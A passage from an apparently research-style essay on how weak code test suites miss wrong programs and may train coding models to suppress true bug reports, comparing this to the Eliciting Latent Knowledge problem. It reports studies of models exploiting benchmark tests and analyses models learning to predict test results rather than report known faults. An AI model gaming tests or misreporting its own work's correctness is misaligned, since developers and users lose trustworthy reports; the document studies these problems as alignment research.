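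Any error in the audit carries over to the estimate. If Rajan's 0.9% held for all the passing DeepSWE attempts, the miss rate there would be below 1% instead of 27%. Applying PatchDiff's estimate of 11% to the three tools' 1,500 attempts gives a miss rate of about 13% for SWE-bench Verified. If the tests also rejected some correct programs, fewer of the failed attempts were wrong, and the miss rate is higher than the table shows.

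Programming contests allow a more direct measurement because contest sites keep large archives of submissions, each with a verdict from the official judge. Researchers can run a new test suite on these programs, which are already known to be right or wrong. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, treats a test suite as a classifier and defines its true negative rate as the share of incorrect programs that it rejects. The miss rate is the share of incorrect programs that it passes.

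*CodeHacker* (2026) applied this check to C++ programs for 2,000 contest problems. CodeContests, a widely used training set, had a true negative rate of roughly 76% to 78%, or a miss rate of about 22% to 24%. Only 71% of its original tests obeyed the constraints in the problem statements, and the researchers discarded the invalid ones before measuring these rates.

This figure is close to those in the table, probably by coincidence. The archived contest programs were mostly written by people, whose mistakes may be easier or harder to catch than a model's. The official judge is also itself a test suite, though usually a better one. Still, the miss rate is around a quarter in two unrelated kinds of measurement, neither of which depends on a deliberate attack.

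At a miss rate of 25%, a model that must judge its code "correct" or "incorrect" still scores higher on average by reporting a bug it knows about. But if it is unsure, it scores higher on average by answering "correct" whenever it thinks its code has more than a one-in-three chance of being right.

Most other work on contest problems reports the false-pass share. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of the programs that pass the tests of APPS, an older training set, are wrong. The share depends heavily on whether slow programs count as wrong. *HARDTESTGEN* also reports that 46% of the programs that pass the CodeContests tests compute the right answers but are too slow for the official tests, so a contest judge would reject them. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced CodeContests, reports a false positive rate of only 4%, which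 evidently doesn't count slow programs as wrong. A model's assessment of its program as "correct, but too slow for large inputs" might therefore match one suite's verdict and contradict another's.

### How researchers strengthen tests

The usual method is differential testing, which runs the submitted program and the reference solution on the same input and compares the results, so nobody has to work out each expected output by hand. EvalPlus, which Jiawei Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, applied this to MBPP and to HumanEval, a similar set of short Python exercises. A language model proposed inputs, a program varied them to make many more, explicit conditions filtered out the invalid ones, and the reference solution supplied the expected outputs. Wu and colleagues note that the larger suites exposed failures that the original HumanEval tests had missed. In 2022, CodeContests had already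 cut its false positive rate from 62% to 4% by using varied inputs and filtering out thinly tested problems.

Randomly varying existing inputs can fail to catch programs that are too slow. He and colleagues give the example of adding up the distances from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program walks from each node to the root separately, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes multiplied by the depth of the tree. Random trees are shallow, so the program finishes quickly and passes. A tree that is one long chain makes it far too slow, but a random generator almost never produces one.

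He and colleagues therefore have a language model describe several flawed solutions, then write programs that generate inputs on which those solutions would fail. The expected outputs come from up to eight human-written solutions and are used only if two of those solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Compared with existing tests, this raised precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, by about 11 percentage points on average and by up to 40 points on harder problems.

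*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) splits test generation between two agents. One writes a program that generates inputs, including corner cases and very large ones, and the other writes a program that checks whether each input obeys the problem's constraints. Failed checks go back to the first agent for correction. In an evaluation on 1.72 million archived submissions, the new tests yielded twice as many usable problems as the originals at any given standard of accuracy.

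Models are worse at this when they have to find faults unaided. *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) compared 15 models, whose overall scores ranged from 29% to 44%. All of them did worse on programs that were too slow than on programs that gave wrong answers. Those models are now old, and newer ones would presumably score higher.

Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in differential testing on 381 patches for Java bugs that had passed the original tests but that earlier researchers had labeled wrong. Randomly generated tests, with expected results taken from the reference solution, caught 274 of the patches (72%). The same improvement would reduce a 25% miss rate to about 7%. The added tests also failed 16 of 257 patches labeled correct. On inspection, ten of those patches had been mislabeled and the other six were false alarms.

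### How often repairs fail

Tests are harder to write for large software projects than for contest problems, which have simple inputs and many known solutions. Project tests must set up databases, import the right modules and call functions in the right order, and models get many of them wrong. Rajan had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests to block the exploits it had found on SWE-bench Verified. The pipeline ran each test on the reference solution before accepting it. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on that solution. The faults that Rajan examined were mundane, such as a wrong import path or an assertion that contradicted the documentation.

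A training team that added such tests without this check would do more harm than good, because correct code would fail and a model that accurately reported its code as correct would lose the self-assessment reward.

Checking that a test passes on the reference solution rules out absurd tests, but not tests that catch nothing. In Rajan's pipeline, a language model judge read each surviving test and voted three times on whether it would block the exploit. In the runs that used the reference check, executing the tests could settle 42 of the judge's positive verdicts, and 16 of those were wrong because the test passed on the faulty patch as well as the reference solution. In the run without the check, the judge found that seven of eight exploitable tasks had been repaired, but execution confirmed only one.

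Eight tasks are too few to say how well repair works in general, and because of a mistake in Rajan's code, the later runs wrote tests against the wrong versions of the exploits. Repair worked far better on training data. A second pass over the SWE-smith attempts brought the number of wrong fixes to 324, and for 290 of them the pipeline produced a test that, when Rajan ran it, passed on the reference solution and failed on the wrong fix. It did the same for all nine wrong fixes in Open-SWE-Traces.

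These successes were easier to achieve because each wrong fix had already given a different answer from the reference solution on some input, so a counterexample existed before the test writer began. The 290 of 324 figure therefore shows how often a known fault can be turned into a working test, but it doesn't cover faults that no probe had found.

Yao and colleagues first had an agent write extra tests from the task description, the existing tests and the reference solution, without seeing any submitted code. Those tests caught 13.4% of the attempts that the full audit had refuted. The researchers then audited up to three attempts per task and ran the resulting tests on every other attempt at the same task. This raised the figure to 72.4%, at about 15% of the cost of a full audit. So the useful tests mostly came from looking at wrong programs. A model in training keeps producing new programs,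 and a team would therefore have to keep collecting its mistakes and extending the suite.

The full audit had refuted only about half of the attempts that the shared tests rejected. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the discrepancy to vague task descriptions, where a test written for one attempt can reject another for a choice that the description left open.

### What a stronger suite still cannot certify

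Many tasks can remain exploitable even after extensive repairs. SWE-bench Pro V2's maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours on an existing benchmark and repaired or retired 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then attacked 100 tasks in the new version with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and found 23 exploitable. For another 35, a patch passed the tests, but the probes could not establish whether it was correct. The same attack succeeded on 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks and 2 of 62 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests agents on the command line, so some suites are much harder to exploit than others. All three exploit counts are lower bounds because the attacker had only two attempts at each task, one with the tests hidden and one with them visible.

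Wu and colleagues point out that adding tests can only reduce the number of programs that pass if the set of submitted programs stays the same. But the new tests may reject correct programs. Researchers who strengthened the tests for SWE-bench Verified in a project called SWE-ABS had to revise or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks because those tests were tied to incidental behavior of the reference solution. Some tests for contest problems have the same fault. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) ran the CodeContests tests on solutions that the dataset lists as correct, and at least one of these solutions failed for 35 of 122 problems. Some of those problems allow several right answers, but the tests accepted only one.

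A repair that makes tests miss fewer wrong programs but reject more correct ones can leave self-assessment no better off, because both kinds of error narrow the gap between the best reports for correct and for wrong code. For example, if a repair cuts the miss rate from 25% to 15% but raises the share of correct programs rejected from zero to 10%, the gap stays at 0.75.

Few model-written test suites avoid both passing wrong code and rejecting correct code. Wu and colleagues describe SWEPatchTest, a benchmark that runs model-written suites against large pools of patches for 619 tasks. The best configuration distinguished the buggy program from the reference solution on 59% of tasks. It met the stricter standard of also accepting every sampled correct patch and rejecting every wrong one on only 9%. That standard is severe because a single misjudged patch fails the whole suite, and the benchmarks'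 official tests, which determine whether a patch counts as correct, mislabel some patches.

Reference solutions can also be wrong. In 15 of the SWE-smith cases that reviewers called harmless, the submitted patch followed the bug report more closely than the reference did. A test based on the reference's behavior would have failed the better patch. Recorded test results can be wrong too. In one project that Wu and colleagues cite, correcting the program that reads the test logs changed the outcome for 79 patches on SWE-bench Verified, without any new tests.

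Even a test that passes every check shows only that two programs behave differently on one input and that the reference solution is correct on that input. Adding the list [1, 2, 3, 4] to the hidden tests would catch the faulty median function from the first example, but it would not reveal that the function crashes on an empty list. The task never said what the median of an empty list should be, so comparing the function with the reference solution can't establish whether that crash is a bug.

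## Can a model tell that its code is wrong when the tests pass it?

A weak test suite can penalize a model for honestly reporting a bug only if the model can detect bugs that the tests miss. If the model can't distinguish its incorrect programs that pass from its correct ones, it has no true reports to suppress, and the reward mostly discourages false alarms. The harm therefore depends on how often models detect such bugs. Few studies measure this directly, and most have a model judge programs that a test suite has already rejected.

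### Judging code by reading it

*The Counterfeit Conundrum* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models could tell if short Python programs met their specifications. Half of the programs were correct, and half were "counterfeits", faulty model-written programs that get past a mild check, such as passing at least 10% of a strengthened test suite. CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and GPT-3.5 scored about 60%, where guessing would score 50%, and they did much worse on the counterfeits than on the correct programs. GPT-4 scored about 80% and had no bias toward calling code correct.

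Some of the failures came from misreading what the code does. When asked to predict a program's output, models other than GPT-4 often gave the output that a correct program would have produced, and GPT-4 sometimes did too. One function for checking brackets had a line that returned False whenever the text contained a closing bracket, but GPT-4 worked through the input "()" as if that line had no effect. In another case, GPT-4 identified that a program ignored capital consonants but called the code correct because it assumed that capitals didn't matter. A test suite with only lowercase inputs would have passed that program, so GPT-4's verdict would have been scored as right.

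*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 173 faulty contest solutions written by models. Each solution passed between 10% and 90% of the official tests. On average, the models called 71.4% of the solutions buggy. But every solution had a bug, so a model that always answered "buggy" would have scored 100%, and the study didn't measure how often models call correct code buggy. The official tests also caught all of these bugs, and models may find it harder to spot bugs that a full suite misses.

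### Judging their own false passes

Zhang came closer to answering the question in an exploratory study that accompanied the MBPP training experiment. Two large models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, each wrote four programs for each of 378 MBPP tasks. Of DeepSeek's 1,512 programs, 1,442 passed the original tests, and 217 of those failed the extra tests. Of MiMo's 1,512, 1,285 passed the original tests, and 175 of those failed the extra tests. Each model then read its own passing programs, without running them, and estimated each one's probability of passing.

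Zhang scored these probabilities by AUC, the same measure as the AUROC in Hathidara's experiments. Here, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen false pass gets a lower probability than a randomly chosen correct program, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

For comparison, the two models also judged each other's programs and programs written by a much smaller model with about 1.5 billion parameters. Brackets show 95% intervals where Zhang reports them.

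| Programs judged | AUC of DeepSeek-V4-Pro | AUC of MiMo-v2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The small model's | 0.894 (0.847 to 0.936) | 0.786 (0.710 to 0.860) |
| Its own | 0.617 (0.555 to 0.679) | 0.639 (0.590 to 0.690) |
| The other large model's | 0.591 | 0.592 |

Both models could usually recognize the small model's false passes, but on their own programs they did only a little better than guessing. Ranking nearly the same programs by length alone gave AUCs of 0.655 for DeepSeek's programs and 0.674 for MiMo's, slightly better than the models' own judgments.

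The last row of the table counts against the idea that models have particular trouble spotting mistakes in their own code. If they did, a different model should have judged the same programs better, but neither model judged the other's programs better than the model that wrote them. In the main comparison, MiMo's AUC on DeepSeek's programs was 0.025 lower than DeepSeek's own, with an interval from −0.090 to +0.040. Zhang classes the result as unresolved because the interval leaves room for a small difference in either direction, and because DeepSeek may be the better judge overall, which could hide a same-author weakness.

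Zhang also varied whether the prompt told the judge that the code was its own or another model's, and found no sign that either judge was more lenient toward its own code. DeepSeek responded differently depending on whether the prompt's claim about who wrote the code was true (p = 0.003), and it tended to judge its own false passes more harshly. The design can't separate that effect from differences between the two sets of programs.

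The gap more likely exists because the large models' programs are harder to judge. A third reader, GPT-5.6, had an AUC of 0.959 on the small model's programs but only 0.756 on DeepSeek's and 0.744 on MiMo's. The last two figures come from a single session, and all three may be inflated because GPT-5.6 had previously reviewed Zhang's code repository.

### Why the gap is hard to interpret

The labels may account for part of the difference. For the small model, only programs that Zhang's audit had confirmed as wrong counted as false passes. For the large models, every passing program that failed the extra tests appears to have counted as one, and some of those tests are faulty. One task asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. Its reference solution has a bug, so 48 of the 102 extra tests expect wrong answers. A judge that rates a correct program for this task highly therefore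 gets a lower AUC.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that only 47.6% of the large models' false passes were really wrong, the share in Zhang's audit of the main small model, and that the large models rated the mislabeled programs like any other correct program, for an AUC of 0.5 on those. If *A* is the AUC on the programs that really are wrong, then

measured AUC = 0.476*A* + 0.524 × 0.5

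DeepSeek's measured 0.617 would then correspond to a true value of about 0.75, and MiMo's 0.639 to about 0.79. MiMo's gap would disappear, because 0.79 matches its score on the small model's code. The calculation shows how much the result depends on the labels, but it doesn't correct the result, because nobody has measured the real share for these models.

The scores may also be inflated, because a model can beat guessing by recognizing which tasks have tricky wording or poor tests, without seeing what is wrong with a particular program. This is possible because most false passes (184 of DeepSeek's 217 and 136 of MiMo's 175) came from tasks on which the model had no correct program to compare them with. When Zhang compared false passes only with correct programs for the same task, DeepSeek's AUC was 0.685 and MiMo's was 0.431, which is below guessing. These figures are based on only 18 and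 24 tasks, respectively, and Zhang does not claim that either model can detect an individual faulty program.

The study covers two models and one set of short Python problems, and Zhang notes that stronger models were already available. It's the most relevant evidence on whether a model can recognize its own false passes, but it supports only the modest claim that the models had some information the original tests lacked, much of it probably about the task rather than the code.

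### Looking inside the model

A model might represent a bug in its code internally without reporting it. Researchers look for this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the numbers a model computes while processing text (its hidden states).

*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Abdulsattar et al., 2026) studied four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The method finds the direction in which a model's hidden states differ between correct and incorrect programs, then scores a new program by how far its hidden state lies along that direction. Earlier work had used this method to pick the correct program from four candidates, with accuracies between 41% and 63% in its best settings, and it was more accurate than picking by the models' own stated confidence.

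Correct and incorrect programs also differ in style, which could confuse the probe. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore made pairs that differed only in a small inserted bug, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, but training on these pairs didn't help. On one benchmark, the probe separated the pairs accurately, but that accuracy didn't carry over to ranking programs that models had written. No single way of building the probe worked best across models and benchmarks.

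A probe can predict success even before the model writes any code. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) recorded the hidden state of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, after it had read each of 444 LiveCodeBench problems but before it wrote anything. A probe on that state predicted whether the first attempt would pass the tests with an AUC of 0.881. The length of the problem statement alone gave 0.657, and the probe still reached 0.842 after the linear effect of length was removed from the hidden states. The model can't have noticed a bug in a program it hadn't written, so the signal must be something like the difficulty of the problem. Zhang's study has the same ambiguity, since most of its signal came from differences between tasks.

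*Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) describes probes that read the hidden states across a whole program, partly to test whether they can locate the faulty line. Locating the line would be closer to a bug report. But *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) cautions that a probe's success doesn't establish that the model's own later computation can use the same information. The model may therefore be unable to report a fault that a probe can find.

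Ribeiro et al. and Di Cicco also labeled code by test results, so their probes, like a self-assessment trained on such labels, learn to predict those results. To find out whether a model represents faults that the tests miss, researchers would have to evaluate the probes on confirmed false passes. Zhang tested a cruder internal signal, the probability that two small models gave to each piece of their own code, on those models' false passes. When programs were matched for length, the signal's AUC was between 0.52 and 0.54, barely better than guessing.

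### Most warnings about passing code may be wrong

A serious objection is that most of a model's bug reports on code that passes the tests may be wrong, because models are poor at judging their own code. In the early batch of 1,000 programs from the earlier table, the tests accepted 660, of which 600 were correct and 60 were wrong. Suppose a model flags 36 of the 60 wrong programs and 60 of the 600 correct ones. It catches 60% of the false passes and raises a false alarm on 10% of the correct programs, for an AUC of 0.75, which is higher than either large model achieved on its own code in Zhang's study. Yet only 36 of its 96 flags, or 37.5%, are right.

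All 96 flags lose reward, and 60 of them are wrong. If the model can't tell its correct flags from its wrong ones, it would get more reward by withdrawing all 96 even under perfect tests, since its verdicts would lose 36 matches with the tests and gain 60. On these programs, then, the weak tests push the model's verdicts in the same direction as perfect tests would. A developer who received the warnings would find five in eight of them baseless and might soon stop reading them. On this view, the reward mostly trains the model to raise fewer false alarms, and saying that it punishes honesty exaggerates the problem.

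Zhang's counts are similar to those in the example. DeepSeek flagged 64 of its own 217 false passes and 175 of its 1,225 correct programs by giving them a probability below 0.5, so 27% of its flags were right. MiMo flagged 17 of its 175 false passes and 37 of its 1,110 correct programs, so 31% were right. Zhang treats these counts as a diagnostic, not a finding. If some of the supposed false passes were actually correct, an even larger share of the flags were false alarms.

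The objection is right that most of the penalties fall on false alarms at this level of skill, but the same penalty also removes the 36 true reports. The reward scores true reports and false alarms the same, so among passing programs, training can't teach the model to keep one and drop the other. With a stronger suite that caught the 60 wrong programs, training would reward the 36 true reports and penalize the 60 false alarms, and the model could learn to tell them apart.

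The 37.5% also understates how reliable the model's warnings are, because the model assesses its program before it knows whether it is among the 660 that pass. Suppose it also flags 60% of the 340 wrong programs that the tests reject, which is another 204. Of its 300 flags, 240 (80%) are then true. The tests confirm 204 (68%), so flagging is still rewarded on average. A model that learned to withhold only the flags it expected the tests to contradict would keep those 204 and drop the other 96, including all 36 that identified bugs the tests missed.

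How many of the penalties fall on true reports depends on three rates. If *s* is the false-pass share, *d* the share of false passes that the model flags, and *f* the share of correct passing programs that it flags by mistake, then

share of penalized flags that are true = *ds* / (*ds* + *f*(1 − *s*))

If the model checked its own code more accurately, flagging 54 of the 60 wrong programs and only 6 of the 600 correct ones, 90% of the penalties would fall on true reports. With this mix of programs, most reports are true when the false-alarm rate is less than a tenth of the detection rate.

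The share of penalized flags that are true depends as much on the test suite as on the model. With the original rates of 60% and 10%, 31% of the penalized flags would be true if the false-pass share were 6.9%, Rajan's first estimate for SWE-smith. If it were 34.4%, as Yao and colleagues found across five benchmarks, 76% would be true.

Better coding, by contrast, lowers the share of a model's flags that are right. In the later batch from the same table, the tests accepted 950 correct programs and 30 wrong ones. A model with unchanged self-checking would flag 18 of the 30 wrong programs and 95 of the 950 correct ones, so only 16% of its flags would be right. To keep that share from falling, self-checking has to improve as the model writes fewer wrong programs.

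### Suspicion, belief and demonstration

The example treats all 96 flags alike, but a model can have very different grounds for raising one. It may only have a suspicion that the code might fail because the problem is hard. It may have a reasoned belief about a specific fault, such as that the median function from the first example returns the upper of the two middle values when the list has even length. Or it may have a demonstrated counterexample, which consists of a valid input, the program's output and the output that the specification requires. For the median function, these are [1, 2, 3, 4], 3 and 2.5.

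When the tests pass wrong code, the Brier score penalizes the model most when it has the strongest evidence of a fault. A model that only suspects a fault might put the chance at 20%, state a 0.8 probability that the code is correct, and receive a penalty of 0.04. If its reasoning leads it to put the chance of a fault at 70%, it states 0.3 and the penalty is 0.49. If it has found a counterexample, it might state 0.01, for a penalty of 0.98.

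Requiring a counterexample also addresses the false-alarm objection, because a correct program doesn't have one. If someone checks each claimed counterexample against the specification, all 60 false alarms will be rejected. That makes counterexamples attractive to reward, but some true reports would be rejected too. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the models gave a correct verdict for 71.4% of the buggy programs, but both a correct verdict and a working counterexample for only 49.9%. So about three in ten correct verdicts came without a working counterexample. The drop varied widely between models. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 82.7% to 75.1%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 80.4% to 48.0%. At the average rate, about 25 of the 36 true reports in the example would come with a working counterexample.

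A model can confirm or dismiss a suspected bug by running the code and seeing what it does. A single run shows that the bracket-checking function returns False on "()", whatever the model expected from reading the code.

Running code also makes it much easier to find a revealing input, which was the main difficulty for Bansal and colleagues' models. When told that a program had a bug, the models proposed valid inputs 86.4% of the time, but only 63.8% of their inputs made the buggy program and an accepted solution give different answers. A model that can run code doesn't have to guess the right input. In the earlier coin problem, it could write a slow program that tries every combination of coins, then compare its answers with the original program's for every amount from 1 to 100. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the programs first give different answers at 6.

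Running code doesn't show what its output should have been. If a median function returns 3 for [1, 2, 3, 4], a model has to know the definition of a median to see that the answer should be 2.5. In Bansal and colleagues' study, models that found an input that exposed a bug also gave the correct expected output about 96% of the time. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports much worse results for code that five models had written for four benchmarks. Even with inputs that triggered the faults and explicit descriptions of the intended behavior, the corrected test suites caught at most about 30% of the faults. The results probably differ partly because contest problems define their outputs exactly, and because a model that finds a revealing input by reasoning has usually understood the bug already.

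The models in Zhang's study had to judge their programs without running them, so their scores may well understate how well a coding agent with a terminal could detect its own false passes. The size of this gap is unknown. Measuring it would require agents that can run their code, a set of their own false passes that people have confirmed as wrong, and a count of how often the agents also report bugs in correct programs.

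## How does this resemble the problem of eliciting latent knowledge?

A code model may have information about a bug that its training gives it no reason to report. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the general problem of how to train a model to report the information it has when the people who label its answers can be fooled. Its two central concepts, the human simulator and the direct translator, closely resemble the test predictor and the correctness judge. Some differences between the two problems make the code problem worse, and others make it much easier to fix.

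### The vault and the diamond

The main example is the SmartVault, a building that protects a diamond. Its sensors and actuators are too complicated for a person to operate, so an AI system chooses the actions. The system's core is a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera will show next. The system searches for a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people, then carries it out.

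Some action sequences produce footage that looks good even though the diamond is gone. The actions might replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so it keeps showing the diamond after a theft. People watching the footage would approve. But a predictor that correctly forecasts this footage must somehow represent the tampering, because the tampering produces the picture.

Developers add a reporter to extract that information. The reporter is a second output that shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. Developers train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer and hope it will also answer honestly in situations people can't follow.

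Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. To define them precisely, they suppose that the predictor and the human labeler each make inferences with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which probabilities link each variable to the ones it depends on. The direct translator reads the predictor's variables and converts them into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the points that contain the diamond and checks whether they are inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the footage alone, and gives that answer.

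If a thief puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that all is well. But when the training set contains only situations that people judge correctly, both reporters give the same answers on all of it and earn the same score, so training could produce either.

### The same parts in code

| In the vault | In code |
|---|---|
| The diamond is in the vault | The program meets its specification |
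| The camera footage | The program's outputs on the hidden test inputs |
| What the predictor represents about the vault | What the model represents about its program |
| The reporter | The self-assessment |
| The human labeler | The hidden tests |
| A theft that people label as safe | A false pass |
| The human simulator | The test predictor |
| The direct translator | The correctness judge |

A suite that tests the median function only on odd-length lists can miss a fault with even-length ones, just as a camera that covers half the room can miss what happens in the other half. If the model has noticed the fault, a direct translator reports it, while a test predictor reports that the function is correct.

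The last row of the table is only approximate. A correctness judge reports whether the code works, whereas a direct translator reports what the model represents as true, which may be wrong. If the model has missed a bug, its direct translator will call the code correct. Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the model understands the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knows it is wrong. By that standard, many confident verdicts on false passes are ordinary errors. The large models in Zhang's study could barely tell their false passes from their correct code when they had to judge their own programs without running them.

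There is also reason to assume that the predictor in the vault example has the relevant knowledge, because it needs to represent the tampering to forecast the footage. This reasoning doesn't carry over to code, since a model can write a median function that passes every odd-length test without representing anything about even lengths. Experiments have to determine whether the model represents the fault, and the answer will differ from bug to bug.

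In both settings, the wrong reporter is useless as a check on the system's other incentives. A human simulator approves any plan that would fool people, so a search guided by its answers still favors tampering. A perfect test predictor approves exactly the programs that pass the tests, so during training it gives the developer no information beyond the test results. After training, when there may be no hidden tests, it predicts how the code would do on tests like the old ones. That prediction has some value, but it leaves out the bugs that such tests miss, which are the ones a user most needs to hear about.

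### How a labeling mistake breaks the tie

Most of the 2021 analysis assumes that people label every training situation correctly. The two reporters then get the same score, so which one training produces depends on something else, such as which is easier to learn. The same is true of self-assessment if the training data contains no false passes. In the early batch of 1,000 programs in the table above, the tests labeled 940 correctly, and an accurate judge and a perfect test predictor would both match all 940 of those labels.

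The other 60 programs were false passes. By the tests' standard, the judge is wrong about all of them and the test predictor is right, so the judge scores 940 and the test predictor scores 1,000. Christiano and colleagues say that if the human ever makes a mistake, "the learning process would prefer the human simulator", because the simulator copies the mistake. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an introduction for general readers, makes the same point with a list of answers marked right or wrong. If one mark is mistaken, the rule "say what the questioner thinks is true" fits the whole list better than the rule "tell the truth".

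Weak tests therefore put a code model in a worse position than the reporter in the basic vault example, because honesty scores lower than dishonesty instead of equally well. But Christiano and colleagues leave labeling mistakes to an appendix. They see several promising ways to remove or tolerate mistakes, and they note that training could produce the human simulator even with perfect labels. They also expect that a method that favored the translator under perfect labels would still favor it if few enough labels were wrong. They acknowledge that some researchers regard wrong labels as the core obstacle.

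The appendix gives a rough idea of how small that number might have to be. If 10,000 examples are enough to train an honest reporter, any error rate well below 1 in 10,000 should be safe. If training takes a billion examples, the corresponding rate is one in a billion, which the appendix describes as possibly achievable with enough care. Test suites have much higher error rates. Rajan confirmed that 0.9% of passing DeepSWE patches were wrong, and even that lower bound would give 90 wrong labels among 10,000 passing programs. The thresholds are rates that should be safe, not the points at which honest reporting breaks down, so 90 wrong labels might still be tolerable in practice.

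### Where the comparison is weaker

The human simulator works from the same evidence as the labeler, the predicted footage, but a code model sees neither the hidden inputs nor the expected outputs. The test predictor's 1,000 matches are therefore an upper limit, reached only if it can guess exactly which bugs the tests will miss. If it can't, the earlier arithmetic shows that reporting a known bug is still the better verdict as long as the tests catch more than half of such bugs. Zhang's MBPP results suggest that a model could guess some of the gaps in the tests, since a check before training had already found most of the tasks where they occurred.

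A test suite is also much simpler than a person. A reporter needs a model of what people know and how they draw conclusions to simulate a human labeler, but it needs only a few plausible inputs and the program's behavior on them to simulate a suite. But a persuasive explanation, which can mislead a human labeler, doesn't affect a suite that only runs the code. Developers can also read the suite line by line and look for gaps.

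Developers of code models can add tests. Christiano and colleagues think extra sensors are worth having but don't want to rely on them, because a capable enough system might get around any set of sensors. They want a method that works in the worst case. Developers of code models usually have a more modest aim, and would be glad to cut the share of wrong programs that pass from 25% to 2%.

Code often also comes with a working reference solution, so a developer can settle many disputes by running both programs. The vault example, however, assumes that nobody can check the diamond independently of the sensors.

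This advantage shrinks for large software projects, where the specification may be vague and the reference solution may be wrong. The 2021 analysis covers only questions with unambiguous answers, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The question of whether a patch is correct often has a less definite answer, and professional developers disagreed about many patches in the experiment that Wu and colleagues describe. If the specification doesn't determine what the program should do, the model may have no definite belief about correctness for a direct translator to report.

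### Is it easier to predict the tests than to judge the code?

Predicting whether a program will pass its tests is in one respect easier than judging whether it is correct, because passing requires the right outputs only on the test inputs, not on every valid input. MBPP has about three tests per task, so a model that could guess them would need to work through only about three cases. To judge correctness, it would have to consider every kind of valid input, such as an empty list.

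A model could guess the hidden tests' inputs from several cues. One is what the test suites in its training usually covered. If programs that mishandle empty lists kept passing, training would reward the model for ignoring that fault. Any visible tests also show the format and size of their inputs, and the hidden inputs are probably similar. The kind of task is another cue. In a repair task, the tests often come from the same change as the developers' fix, so they are likely to cover the reported bug but may miss damage elsewhere, as they did in half of the patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu judged wrong by hand. The model can more easily judge whether its patch handles the reported case than whether the patch is correct, and the easier judgment may predict the test result better.

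In another respect, predicting the tests is harder than judging correctness. Tests reject a program because it has a fault, so a model has to find faults to predict rejections, just as it would to judge correctness. It then also has to work out whether the tests would reach each fault.

Whether predicting the test results is easier than judging the code depends on how the model forms its verdict. A model that traces the program on a few ordinary inputs will rarely find an unusual bug, so predicting the results takes it less work. If the model searches for bugs first, it has to do extra work to predict the results. Nobody appears to have measured which description fits current models better.

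Predicting whether code will pass its tests can be hard even for a model that can see them. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which a fine-tuned model of about 2 billion parameters was given a problem description, a function and all of its tests. The model predicted whether every test would pass with an AUROC of 0.80. Because it could see the tests, most of its mistakes presumably came from misjudging what the code would do. A current model should be much better at following the code, but if the tests were hidden, it would also have to guess their inputs.

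A model can also earn much of the self-assessment reward without either skill, by estimating how hard the problem is. Di Cicco's probe probably relied on difficulty too when it was applied before the model had written any code.

### A reporter that reasons for itself

The name "human simulator" suggests a reporter that aims to say what people want to hear. On a dissenting reading, the difficulty lies with a broader class of reporters, including the human simulator, that work out answers for themselves instead of drawing on the predictor's knowledge. Such a reporter may reason much as a person does without trying to imitate anyone. It fails on hard questions because it learned from questions that people could answer, which didn't teach it to answer harder ones.

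Christiano and colleagues allow for this reading. One of their counterexamples is a reporter that draws better conclusions from the footage than any human observer would, but still relies on human concepts and so misses tampering that only the predictor's own knowledge could reveal.

A self-assessment could go wrong in the same way. The model might judge its finished program only by its length, its style and the apparent difficulty of the task, without forecasting the tests or using anything it had worked out while writing the code. In Zhang's study, length alone did slightly better than the large models' own judgments. A model relying on such cues might call the faulty median function correct just because it looks like a normal short solution.

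If this is what happens, stronger tests are only part of the fix. Adding an even-length list to the tests would stop the reward from favoring the wrong verdict, but it wouldn't by itself connect the verdict to what the model knew. This problem is probably easier for code than for the vault, because the vault's reporter has to translate from an internal format that people may not understand. A code model often reasons in ordinary language before it answers, and if its reasoning contains the sentence "this ignores even lengths", the self-assessment can repeat it.

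### Which remedies carry over?

Christiano and colleagues test proposed remedies in a kind of game, where a "builder" suggests a training method and a "breaker" describes a plausible case in which it would produce the wrong reporter. One such case is enough to reject the method, so the counterexamples show that a remedy can fail but give little evidence of how often it would. In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center also ran a contest for new ideas. Its *ELK prize results* report 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, and give counterexamples to the main families of proposals.

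One remedy improves the labels by having a person operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label what really happened. The closest equivalent for code is to plant bugs in working programs. Whoever plants a bug knows it is there, so a model that calls the program correct loses reward even if the tests pass. The remedy can fail for the vault if the reporter learns to report every trick people could think of but not the ones they couldn't. Similarly, a code model might learn to report planted bugs but still predict test results when reporting on its own mistakes, which may look quite different from the planted ones.

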